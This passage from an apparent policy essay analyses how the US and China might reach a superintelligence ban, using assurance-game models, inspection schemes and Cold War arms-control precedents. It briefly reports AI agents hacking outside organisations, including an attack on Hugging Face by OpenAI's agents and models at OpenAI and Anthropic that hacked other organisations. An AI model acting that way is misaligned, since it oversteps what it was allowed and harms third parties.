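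Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wants safety talks kept entirely separate from the economic contest, so that neither country uses the risk of extinction as leverage. She notes that the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian has warned that the talks could become another attempt at containment. A trade threat would seem to confirm that warning. But complete separation may no longer be possible, because the two governments have made their AI dialogue part of their trade consultations.

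Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed another kind of pressure in 2024. The United States would build a large lead, use part of it to make superintelligence safe, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would let America pull so far ahead without attacking, or that Washington would still care about safety rules once it was winning. Katzke and Futerman argue that Chinese spies could erase the lead by stealing the research, and that China would have more reason to use force if they couldn't. Aschenbrenner's plan is also of little use to anyone who wants a ban, because the United States would enforce the rules with the technology the ban is supposed to prevent.

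### Who should go first?

| Order of moves | Who favours it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| America first | Rendall and colleagues, alongside joint efforts | China might use the time to catch up |
| Both at once | Katzke and Futerman; MIRI, in its draft agreement | The two sides need some trust before they can negotiate |
| Pressure first | Salib and Goldstein; Aschenbrenner | The threat looks like containment |
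| China first | Bessent, in effect | China would be stopping while it was behind |

People who want America to go first can point out that the United States has the lead and so can more easily bear the risk. American statements about dominance also created much of the doubt. A Chinese negotiator could fairly ask why Washington wanted limits on Chinese laboratories when it had no published limits on its own. CCTV raised nearly the same point in its September 2026 post, when it asked for proof that American rules would bind American companies.

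Rendall and colleagues add that China may not be racing towards superintelligence. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and fear that American talk of a race could provoke a real one. If they are right, American restraint would only have to keep China from starting a project, rather than get it to abandon one it valued.

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, disagrees. As Roussel and colleagues recount, he cites the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion as it works toward superintelligence, and concludes that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The plan is a good reason not to assume that China would follow a US moratorium, although it is one company's plan rather than a national project.

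His objection is much stronger against a complete halt than against a small step. Suppose America has the same payoffs as China in the assurance game, and both countries will otherwise race. Racing gives America 2, while halting first gives it 4 if China follows and 0 if it does not, so America should halt first only if China is more likely than not to follow. A small step that lowered America's payoff by 0.2 would be worthwhile if it had more than a 10 per cent chance of leading both countries to stop, since stopping together would add 2.

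Acting together seems to avoid the risk of stopping alone. Katzke and Futerman suggest a conditional commitment, in which one country credibly promises to stop if the other does. MIRI's draft similarly binds both countries from the day it takes effect. But Katzke and Futerman admit that no realistic promise between states would be strong enough when survival is at stake, so each country would also have to check what the other was doing.

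One government still has to propose a simultaneous halt. Doing so reveals that it is frightened, and the other may try to exploit that by holding out for better terms. Negotiators could also spend years on the details while laboratories in both countries kept working. A simultaneous ban may therefore need a first move to start talks, even though neither country has to stop first.

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued that the two countries should share advanced AI instead of giving it up. They thought a promise to exchange models would fail because either country could develop a better one in secret, so they proposed a joint laboratory with the best researchers and the most computing power in the world. Each country would get its own version of every model and roughly half of the computing power for running them.

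Goldstein and Salib called AI disarmament a "nonstarter". They argued that countries that build fewer nuclear weapons can spend the money on something better, but countries that give up advanced AI also lose its benefits to medicine and the economy. This is a serious objection to broad limits on AI, but a weaker one to a ban on superintelligence that leaves existing models in use. Such a ban would still require countries to give up more than nuclear reductions did. Their proposed laboratory might prevent a race between countries, but if it stayed at the frontier as they intended, it could end up building superintelligence itself. By October 2026 they had turned to trade threats, which suggests that they no longer expected shared interests to be enough.

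Some Chinese officials may distrust even an equal deal. Mark Beall, in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), recalls telling someone in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade to build nuclear coordination. The person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." An official who thinks this way expects to lose from joint restraint even if the other side keeps its word. Better terms might persuade such an official, but proof of American sincerity would not.

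Bessent's remark that the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause" implies that China must act first. This view has some merit. Outsiders can learn more about American laboratories than about Chinese ones, so American leaders might learn more from a visible Chinese step than Chinese leaders would from an American one. American leaders need reassurance too, and the same reasoning about signals applies equally to a Chinese step.

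But a China with a belief of 0.4 has no reason to stop first. It would give up its chance to catch up while the chip controls remained, and the United States could take the advantage without stopping in return. If each government waits for the other, both will keep racing even in a game where both would rather stop. China could more plausibly start with something small, such as publishing rules for its own largest training runs, and Osgood's scheme works whichever side begins.

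### How inspections lower the risk

The value of 0 for stopping alone assumes that America could cheat for a long time without China noticing. If inspectors caught the cheating early and China could restart its own programme, the loss would be smaller. Keeping the other values in the assurance game the same, China would need less trust:

| Value to China of stopping alone | China stops if p is above |
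|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 1.5 | 1/3 |

In the last case, Chinese leaders with a belief of 0.4 would stop without any costly American signal. Good inspections would achieve as much as a trade penalty of 1 without making Washington look hostile.

Inspections also make cheating less tempting. Return to the prisoner's dilemma, in which racing alone is worth 5 to China. If inspectors have a two-thirds chance of catching China in time for America to resume racing, the expected value of cheating is:

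5 × 1/3 + 2 × 2/3 = 3

China now gets less from continuing while America stops than the 4 it gets if both stop, so the prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game. If inspectors are equally good at catching America, stopping alone is worth about 1.3 to China and the threshold falls to 0.4. China would then be roughly at the threshold before America makes any special effort to win its trust.

Katzke and Futerman therefore think that verification can work even if it is far from perfect. They expect the data centres needed for superintelligence to be hard to hide, and would also use whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into chips. They think a lack of political will is a greater obstacle than verification.

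Katzke and Futerman also discuss why arms control is rare despite its benefits. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found that inspections often reveal too little to prove compliance or so much that they endanger a country's security. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later argued that this problem is worst when military and civilian versions of a technology look alike and it is used throughout society. AI in general fits that description, and Katzke and Futerman do not expect arms control for all AI to succeed. They are more hopeful about superintelligence because it would need unusually large data centres and no economy depends on it yet.

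That hope depends on where the limits are set. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would also supervise the training of ordinary models at companies that already serve businesses and governments, so they could learn a great deal that has nothing to do with superintelligence. If the limits applied only to the very largest training runs, inspectors would see fewer secrets but might miss a dangerous system built with less computation. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that more efficient methods, or training spread over many sites, would make the inspectors' job harder.

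Early detection helps only if the cheated country can still respond. Under MIRI's draft, a country that left the ban would first have to give up its large chip clusters, so it could not quickly build superintelligence. For China, this exit rule would push the value of stopping alone back towards 0, so China would need more trust before it signed. Easier exit terms would reduce that need but would also make a sudden breakout more likely.

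The two governments could test inspections before either halted its work on superintelligence. A joint trial at a few declared data centres would show how often inspectors detected a hidden training run. One government would still have to admit inspectors first, but it would risk some secrets rather than its competitive position.

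## What happened when states moved first in past arms control?

Since 1963, American and Soviet leaders have several times stopped testing a weapon, or given one up, before the other side agreed to do the same. The other side followed if it already wanted the same result, and otherwise ignored the move or cheated. China took no part in most of these moves, but it had to decide whether to join the treaties that followed. It signed a nuclear test ban only after finishing the tests it wanted.

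### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests

American, British and Soviet diplomats began negotiating a nuclear test ban in 1958 but could not agree on how many inspections to allow. On 10 June 1963 President John F. Kennedy announced new high-level talks in Moscow. To show good faith, he also said the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and would "not be the first to resume", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech* reports that the Columbus Dispatch, an Ohio newspaper, called the speech an "appeasement cue".

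Soviet newspapers printed Kennedy's speech in full. On 25 July, 45 days after the speech, negotiators initialled a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that the speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt.

Kennedy had given up little. The United States had finished its latest atmospheric tests seven months earlier and could keep testing underground. American aircraft could collect radioactive debris from a Soviet test without entering Soviet airspace, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

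Khrushchev also had his own reasons to agree. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous October, and he was quarrelling bitterly with China. According to a second State Department note on the talks, he did not press Harriman for the non-aggression pact he had wanted alongside the test ban. Both governments had arranged the Moscow talks before Kennedy spoke, so his pledge probably sped up an agreement both leaders wanted.

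### Germs, tests and short-range weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered American stocks destroyed, without asking for anything in return. His advisers thought germs were too unpredictable to be of much military use. They also feared that such cheap weapons would help poorer countries more than the United States, which already had nuclear weapons.

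The Soviet Union had wanted a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons, but in 1971 it accepted one on biological weapons alone. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, has no inspections. Within two years of signing, Soviet leaders were secretly expanding their programme through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug maker and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

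Nixon's move was sincere, and he gave up more than Kennedy had because he destroyed weapons. It led to a treaty, but the Soviets did not restrain themselves. Nobody in Moscow could easily check what American laboratories were doing, and some Soviet scientists later said they had never believed that the Americans had stopped.

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the halt several times. President Ronald Reagan's officials replied that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests, that they could not verify a ban, and that the United States needed to test new warheads. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the halt, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

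Gorbachev gave up over 18 months of testing, far more than Kennedy had. But Reagan's government cared more about testing than about a ban, so proof of Soviet sincerity made little difference. The halt did weaken the argument that Moscow would never accept monitoring, because in 1986 Gorbachev let private American scientists set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site.

The quickest reply to a first move came in 1991. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range nuclear missiles and remove other short-range nuclear weapons from its ships. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, along with a one-year halt to nuclear tests.

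A failed coup in Moscow that August had made both presidents afraid that small nuclear weapons would go missing as the Soviet Union fell apart. Bush therefore wanted to remove the weapons quickly, and a treaty would have taken years. But the two governments did not agree on any inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises.

### China and the first test ban

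In 1963, China was trying to build its first nuclear weapon and had already warned Moscow not to promise on its behalf that it would never make any. On 31 July, six days after negotiators initialled the test ban, Beijing made a much more sweeping proposal. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* called for a conference of the world's heads of government on abolishing nuclear weapons. Under the text in Peking Review (1963), every country would have promised not to use, make, test, import or export them.

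Beijing could safely propose this because neither Washington nor Moscow would accept it. Beijing also had a fair point, since the treaty still allowed underground testing by the countries that had already mastered it.

China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. In *The Atomic Bomb, Statement of the Government* (1964), the Chinese government called the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty a "big fraud" meant to "consolidate the nuclear monopoly of the three nuclear powers". It also said American threats had forced it to build the bomb, and promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

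The Global Times made much the same complaint about Amodei in 2026, that the leaders want everyone to stop now because they are ahead. In 1963 the suspicion was partly right. While Harriman was in Moscow, Kennedy told him to ask Khrushchev how to limit or prevent China's nuclear development, and whether the Soviet Union would act against it or accept American action. Khrushchev did not take up the idea. But China would almost certainly have built the bomb anyway, because its programme was eight years old by then.

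China never signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. It carried out its last atmospheric test in October 1980, and in 1986 it announced that it would hold no more atmospheric tests. It accepted the same limit as the other powers about two decades late, once it could test underground.

### Testing until July 1996

After the Cold War, China kept testing nuclear weapons as the other nuclear powers stopped one by one. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States on 23 September 1992. France paused in 1992 but held a final series in 1995 and early 1996. China tested two days after the last American test and seven more times after that.

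China supported a complete ban on nuclear tests while it was still testing. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1996), which announced a test on 8 June, noted that China had publicly called for a comprehensive test ban treaty as early as October 1993. China also held a test that month. President Bill Clinton had warned that the United States might resume testing if another country tested first, but he responded to China's test only by ordering preparations to resume.

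Negotiations on the treaty began in Geneva in 1994. China wanted the treaty to allow nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, but dropped this demand in June 1996. It also worried that other countries would use inspections to spy on it. The final text requires 30 of the executive council's 51 members to approve an on-site inspection, which is harder to obtain than the simple majority some governments preferred.

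*Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1996) announced a successful nuclear test on 29 July and a halt to testing from the next day. Beijing said it was responding to the wishes of countries without nuclear weapons. But according to Our China Story's *Chinese government suspended nuclear testing*, the statement also said that China had built a small but effective nuclear force after more than 30 years of effort. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September, the day it opened for signature. The Chinese Foreign Ministry emphasises that only the United States, the host country, signed before it.

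American restraint mattered, because China would hardly have stopped testing while the United States continued. But China took nearly four years to stop, and the timing fits the completion of its test programme better than a change in its view of American motives. China had held 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand, so Chinese scientists had some reason to want a few more before a permanent ban.

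China also got the equal terms it did not get in 1963. When it announced its halt to testing, the Chinese government asked for a "fair, reasonable and verifiable" treaty with universal membership and no expiry date. The 1996 treaty bans all members from carrying out any nuclear explosion. It has not entered into force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it. Both have said they are observing a halt to testing, although the United States now accuses China of resuming tests.

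China's record on other treaties is similar. It had long condemned the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, but joined in 1992 as one of the five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984 and was an original member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and bans chemical weapons for all members. China has accepted binding limits, and even foreign inspectors at its chemical plants, but it has not accepted a limit on the number of its nuclear weapons.

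### "You first" on nuclear cuts

China's usual reason for not joining nuclear disarmament is that the largest nuclear powers must cut first. In 1982 it told the United Nations that it would join in if the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing, improving and making nuclear weapons and reduced their arsenals by half. Both countries have since cut by far more than half. The American arsenal has shrunk from about 23,000 warheads to just over 5,000, and Russia's has fallen even further from its peak. China now asks for "drastic and substantive" reductions without giving a figure.

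China's complaint about unequal numbers has become much weaker since 1982, when the United States had roughly 100 times as many warheads as China. It now has about eight times as many. A sceptic would conclude that Beijing changes its conditions when Washington gets close to meeting them. That is a little unfair, because Washington and Moscow kept improving their weapons and so never fully met China's 1982 condition.

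China caused part of that change. Hui Zhang (2026), in *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen*, puts its arsenal at about 620 warheads, more than double the 2019 figure, and the Pentagon expects over 1,000 by 2030. China built most of its current warheads while the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, still limited American and Russian forces. Those limits did not lead China to restrain its own build-up, though Chinese planners could cite American missile defences, which might stop a small Chinese retaliatory strike, as a reason for it.

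### What changed in November 2026

On 16 October 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that asking China to join disarmament talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible, the news site iFeng reported. The same day, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a UN committee that the state with the largest arsenal had a "special and primary responsibility" to cut it, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026).

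Five weeks later, on 19 November, Xi hosted Trump and Russian President Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, the first meeting of all three countries' leaders. In their statement, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula that Reagan and Gorbachev first used in 1985. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set no limits and gave no date for the dialogue.

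The most interesting change was that Xi did not repeat the demand for deep American and Russian cuts before China would engage in arms control, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes. He called for the eventual abolition of nuclear weapons, which is old Chinese policy. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) reports that he also asked for ways to communicate in a crisis.

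Trump was more specific that morning, telling Fox News that China had offered to stop building nuclear weapons if the United States cut 2,000 of its own. If he is right, China has set a condition that would leave the United States with about 3,000 warheads, still nearly five times as many as China. The two countries would also be trading concessions, so the United States would not have to finish its cuts before China did anything. But only Trump has described the offer, and he said that accepting it would be "a hard thing" for him, although he also said a country needs only about ten nuclear weapons.

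Xi's silence is weak evidence of a new policy. As host, he had good reason not to lecture his guests if he wanted the summit to succeed, and Li had stated the old position only a month before. A dialogue about risk is also a smaller step than the disarmament talks that Mao Ning had called impossible. Three days before the summit, she spoke of "strategic stability" and not of reductions, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026* (2026).

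Other officials gave different impressions of how far the talks might go. The Russian news agency Sputnik reported that, after a call between Rubio and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, the State Department said both considered substantive talks between leaders essential to aims that included denuclearisation. The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told reporters, including Sputnik's, that the meeting could be a starting point, but that nobody had grounds to say formal talks would begin soon.

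Before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) suggested that a commitment to expert dialogue, with clear orders to start it, would be a significant outcome. The leaders made the commitment but published no orders. Feng (2026), in *Donald Trump’s Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China’s Hands*, expected little more, because he thinks Beijing promises talks and threatens to leave them to try to win concessions. Recent events give his view some support. American and Chinese officials met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China then declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

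Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, blames mistrust on both sides. Each government sees its own nuclear policy as a response to the other's and tends to assume the worst about its rival. Writing two months before the summit, he saw little prospect of arms control agreements soon and recommended smaller steps on openness and restraint. The summit fits that forecast, since China has become willing to join three-way talks but has not yet agreed to any limits in them.

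### A simultaneous promise on climate

The best precedent for China and the United States moving together comes from climate policy. On 12 November 2014 in Beijing, Xi and President Barack Obama announced their targets together after months of private talks. Obama promised to cut American greenhouse gas emissions 26 to 28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025. Xi promised that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030 and that non-fossil sources would supply about a fifth of its energy by then.

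For years, politicians in each country had used the other's inaction as an excuse. The joint announcement removed that excuse, and nearly every country signed up to the Paris Agreement a year later. Although the two countries made their promises simultaneously, Washington had already made a small, visible move of its own in the June before the announcement, when Obama's government proposed limits on emissions from American power stations.

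Each country chose its own target, and China's let its emissions grow for up to 16 more years. China also had domestic reasons to act, including air pollution and a growing solar industry. China stayed in the Paris Agreement both times Trump withdrew the United States. An agreement on superintelligence could not allow this much leeway, because if one country left and built it, the other's restraint would achieve nothing.

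### What the replies had in common

| First move | Did the other side want the same result? | Could it check? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, 1963 | Yes | Yes, from fallout | A treaty in 45 days |
| Nixon, 1969 | Only on paper | No | A treaty and secret cheating |
| Gorbachev, 1985 | No | Mostly, from seismic waves | More American tests |
| Bush, 1991 | Yes | Hardly | Matching cuts in eight days |
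| Halts by the other nuclear powers, 1990–1992 | China did, but not yet | Mostly, from seismic waves | A Chinese halt in 1996 |

What the other side wanted explains the results better than how much the first mover gave up. Kennedy got a treaty after giving up almost nothing, while Gorbachev's much larger sacrifice did not bring a halt. A sacrifice can change what a rival believes about the country making it, but it does not make the rival want a ban. Fear helped in 1963 and 1991, when both governments had just seen the same danger in a crisis. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents has not yet alarmed Trump or Xi in the same way.

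Five cases are too few for a firm rule, and historians remember the moves that produced results. American and Soviet leaders also made many offers that their rivals ignored and almost everyone has forgotten. The success rate of first moves is probably lower than in the table.

### Where AI differs

China's way of joining the test ban would not work for superintelligence. China finished its nuclear tests, kept what it had learned, and then helped to ban further tests. Its four-year delay did not cause any country to lose a war, but a country that insisted on finishing its superintelligence before signing a ban would defeat the ban's purpose.

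A lead also matters more in AI than it did in nuclear arms control. In 1963 and 1991 both sides had enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other, so neither could win by cheating a little. In AI, the leader fears losing an advantage that might prove decisive, and the country behind fears never catching up. A single failure could also be catastrophic. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still got the bomb. The commentary on the treaty draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats even one superintelligence as comparable in danger to a mass nuclear exchange.

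Nuclear tests and anthrax had no customers, but AI has more than a billion users and the backing of some of the world's most valuable companies. On the day Trump said ten nuclear weapons were enough, he told the APEC summit he did not want to "destroy the tremendous potential" of AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026).

Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, accepts that governments and companies want AI for their own advantage. He argues that a shared sense of danger may still be enough to make rivals cooperate, since hostile states have worked together to protect the ozone layer and limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The ozone case is less encouraging than it looks because chemical companies could sell substitutes for the banned gases, while nobody has a safe substitute for superintelligence.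 Ordinary AI might serve as one if the ban left enough of it unrestricted.

Compliance is also harder to verify. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and sensors thousands of kilometres away can detect all but the smallest. A training run produces no such signal, and although satellites can find a large data centre, they cannot tell whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The same treaty draft therefore suggests that inspectors be able to reach any sizeable cluster of chips within 12 hours from an international airport. These inspections would be routine, whereas the ones China bargained hard over in 1996 would follow only a suspected explosion.

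Biological weapons are the closest match to AI, since a laboratory that makes vaccines can also make weapons and looks the same from outside. The United States sincerely moved first, and the Soviet Union then cheated on a large scale. However, the Soviet Union could hide its weapons programme inside a drug company, while the chips needed for frontier training would be harder to conceal.

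## Which American steps could Beijing see and believe?

In 1969 Soviet officials had no good way to check that American laboratories had stopped making biological weapons, so Nixon's sincerity did little to restrain the Soviets. An American step towards a ban on superintelligence could fail for the same reason if China couldn't observe it. The step would also be better evidence of American intentions if it required the United States to give something up and Washington could not quickly reverse it. But a president would want to know how vulnerable the step would leave the country if China did not follow.

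No step does well on all four tests, because the sacrifices most likely to convince Beijing are the ones a president would most regret if China carried on.

| Step | Can China observe it? | Cost to the United States | How fast can Washington reverse it? | Exposure if China does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential statement of mutual restraint | Yes | Very low | In a day | None |
| Freeze on new chip rules | Yes | Low | In days | Low |
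| Easing existing chip rules | Yes | Moderate | In days, but the chips stay in China | Moderate |
| Federal law that halts training once China does | Yes | None until China acts | In months or years | Very low |
| Pause at American laboratories | Only with inspectors | High | In days | High if it lasts |
| Inspections of American data centres | Yes | Moderate | In a day, but China keeps what it has learned | Moderate |

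### Statements and freezes

Trump could amend his January 2025 order so that it seeks mutual restraint instead of committing the country to AI dominance. Chinese officials would read the new text within hours, but he could restore the old one just as quickly. They would also compare it with his earlier remarks. Two days before Xi arrived in September, Trump told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that he would keep the American lead over China, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He was using the word for AI in general, so a new statement would have to define what the two countries should refrain from building. The statement would be most useful if it announced further steps, which Osgood's scheme requires anyway.

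A freeze on new chip rules would limit what American officials do as well as what they say. The truce of October 2025, when both governments suspended their newest export controls, is a precedent. Each government could see whether the other was keeping its side. But they published no joint text, and Washington suspended its measure for only one year, until 9 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* explains, so the threat of that measure remained. Washington issued its rule on rented chips a week after that date.

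Washington could start by postponing that rule's February 2027 licensing deadline while talks continued. The Treasury helped write the rule and also leads the AI talks, so Bessent would not have to win over a hostile department first. Still, the delay would be weak evidence of a safety motive. The older controls would remain, so a government that wanted dominance could agree to the delay without losing much.

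### The dilemma over chips

Easing the existing controls would be a larger concession, but Washington has repeatedly charged for it. Bessent called the August 2025 deal for a share of Nvidia's Chinese revenue a "beta test" and asked "why not expand it?", according to Fortune (2025). Beijing had little reason to see that deal, or the later one for the H200, as a goodwill gesture, since a government that only wanted the money would have done the same. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that opposed the H200 sales, cited reports that China would limit purchases and exclude the chips from its subsidy programmes.

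Even free access to chips would be ambiguous evidence that Washington feared superintelligence. It would suggest that Washington had stopped trying to contain China, but a government that feared superintelligence might want fewer AI chips in every country, including its own. Chinese officials could conclude instead that the Americans had become friendlier or wanted to sell more chips.

Easing chip export controls also makes a ban harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 H100s would take about 12 days to complete the largest training run their draft agreement permits, and 100,000 would take less than three hours. The H200 calculates just as fast, so every large shipment adds chips that inspectors would have to find and watch.

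Washington could tighten its export rules again, but it could not recover chips already sold. After it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, without a licence. The May 2026 guidance closed that gap but let data centres keep using the chips they already had, according to The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*.

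If Washington keeps the export controls, it can offer China relief from them for joining a ban and withhold that relief if China cheats. MIRI's draft also depends on export controls against countries that don't join. But the controls convince many people in Beijing that Americans want to hold China back, which makes China less likely to join. The offer of relief may also be losing its appeal. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes the absence of chip controls from the May summit partly to Beijing feeling less urgency to get them eased.

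One way out is to change which countries the controls target. An essay in the South China Morning Post proposed a conditional treaty that would restrict AI only when models came close to causing global threats. Afterwards, the two countries would govern computing power "on equal terms" and the one-sided American controls would end. Washington could promise this in advance by announcing that its chip rules will apply to countries outside a ban, and that China will leave the list once it has joined and inspections have begun. Sanders proposed a rougher version of the same principle in March 2026. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed safeguards, and would restrict chip exports to countries without AI safety laws of their own.

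Washington could also limit chip sales to declared data centres that admit inspectors. Under the H200 rule of January 2026, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, as the law firm Covington (2026) explains. Inspectors could record each chip's serial number during testing. China would probably want its own observers in the laboratory, because its internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about back doors.

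An amnesty for smuggled chips might be better still. If Washington promised not to punish owners who declared their chips, it would make the register that a ban needs more complete without adding any computing power. American politicians would dislike rewarding smugglers, and the owners would have to trust the promise.

### A law that waits for China

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an American law banning superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. According to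 the sponsors' summary, neither the ban nor the pause depends on what China does.

This law would be a very strong signal to Beijing, because a government seeking dominance would be unlikely to threaten its own developers with prison. It would also leave the United States exposed. Roll Call reports that Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement.

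Congress could pass a conditional law now that limits training once China adopts the same limit and admits inspectors. If China broke the limit, American companies could resume. The other steps are meant to persuade Beijing that American motives are good, but this one would oblige even an insincere American government to stop if China did. In the assurance game, it would raise p, the probability that America stops, without changing anyone's opinion of American motives.

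Much would depend on who decides whether China has met the condition. In 1810 Congress promised that if either Britain or France stopped interfering with American shipping, the United States would cut off trade with the other. Napoleon said he would comply, President James Madison took him at his word, and France went on seizing American ships. A conditional AI law could fail in the same way, or it could fail because a president who disliked the ban refused to certify that China had complied. Congress could give the decision to a technical body and require the president to publish reasons for overruling it.

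### Pausing and admitting inspectors

In July 2026 the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations. Both paused training on new models and largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress. Beijing had to take the companies' word that they had paused, because satellite images cannot show whether computers are training a model or running one for ordinary use.

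A pause is therefore convincing only if inspectors can confirm it. If the American lead is still about six months, a three-month pause that China did not match would use up half of it. That sacrifice would suggest that Americans were afraid of the technology, which a sale of chips would not. But laboratories can restart within days, so Beijing could not conclude much from the first few weeks.

Washington could invite Chinese inspectors to one large data centre before any pause. The main risk is that the visitors would learn secrets about how American companies connect and run their chips. The trial could follow a Cold War model. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured one nuclear explosion at each country's test site to see whether their instruments could verify a limit on the size of tests. A treaty with that limit took effect two years later.

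Private companies own most American data centres, so the government would need their consent or a new law to allow inspections. Chinese officials would read that law closely. The 1998 law that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. A similar clause for AI would make an invitation to inspect worth much less.

### How long would an American promise last?

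China has to estimate both whether the United States will stop and whether it will stay stopped. In the earlier example, a costly signal raised China's belief that America was sincere to 0.73, just above the two-thirds it needed to stop. If Chinese leaders also saw a 10 per cent chance that the next president would abandon the ban, the probability of a lasting American halt would fall just below two-thirds, and China would race. A small doubt about the future can therefore undo a convincing signal, although this calculation is too pessimistic if inspectors would notice the change and China could restart.

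American presidents have given Beijing reason to doubt that American commitments will last. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying with it. In 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, citing Russian violations. Iran's experience is probably the most worrying for China, because Iran had already shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad when the United States left the deal.

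A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the morning after the November election, that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats. If all 56 voted for a treaty, they would still need 11 Republicans. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, three years after Clinton and China signed it.

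Ratification would not stop a president from withdrawing from a treaty. In December 1978 President Jimmy Carter announced that he would end the American defence treaty with Taiwan so that he could establish relations with Beijing. He did not ask the Senate, and when members of Congress sued, the Supreme Court dismissed the case. Chinese leaders benefited from Carter's decision, so they know that a president can leave a treaty the Senate has approved.

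An ordinary law is harder for a president to undo, because only Congress can repeal it. Congress can also approve an international agreement by a majority in both houses, as it did in 1972 for an interim agreement limiting American and Soviet missiles. The Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate first, which would require four Republicans on Hashim's numbers. If a ban rested on both an international agreement and a domestic law, the law would remain in force after a president withdrew from the agreement, although the president could enforce it weakly.

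Physical measures would make an American promise far more durable because they could outlast any president. Scher and colleagues mention giving each country switches that could permanently shut down the other's chip clusters, or moving important equipment to third countries that could seize it. But such measures would also let a rival turn off much of the American AI industry.

### What Congress and the states could signal

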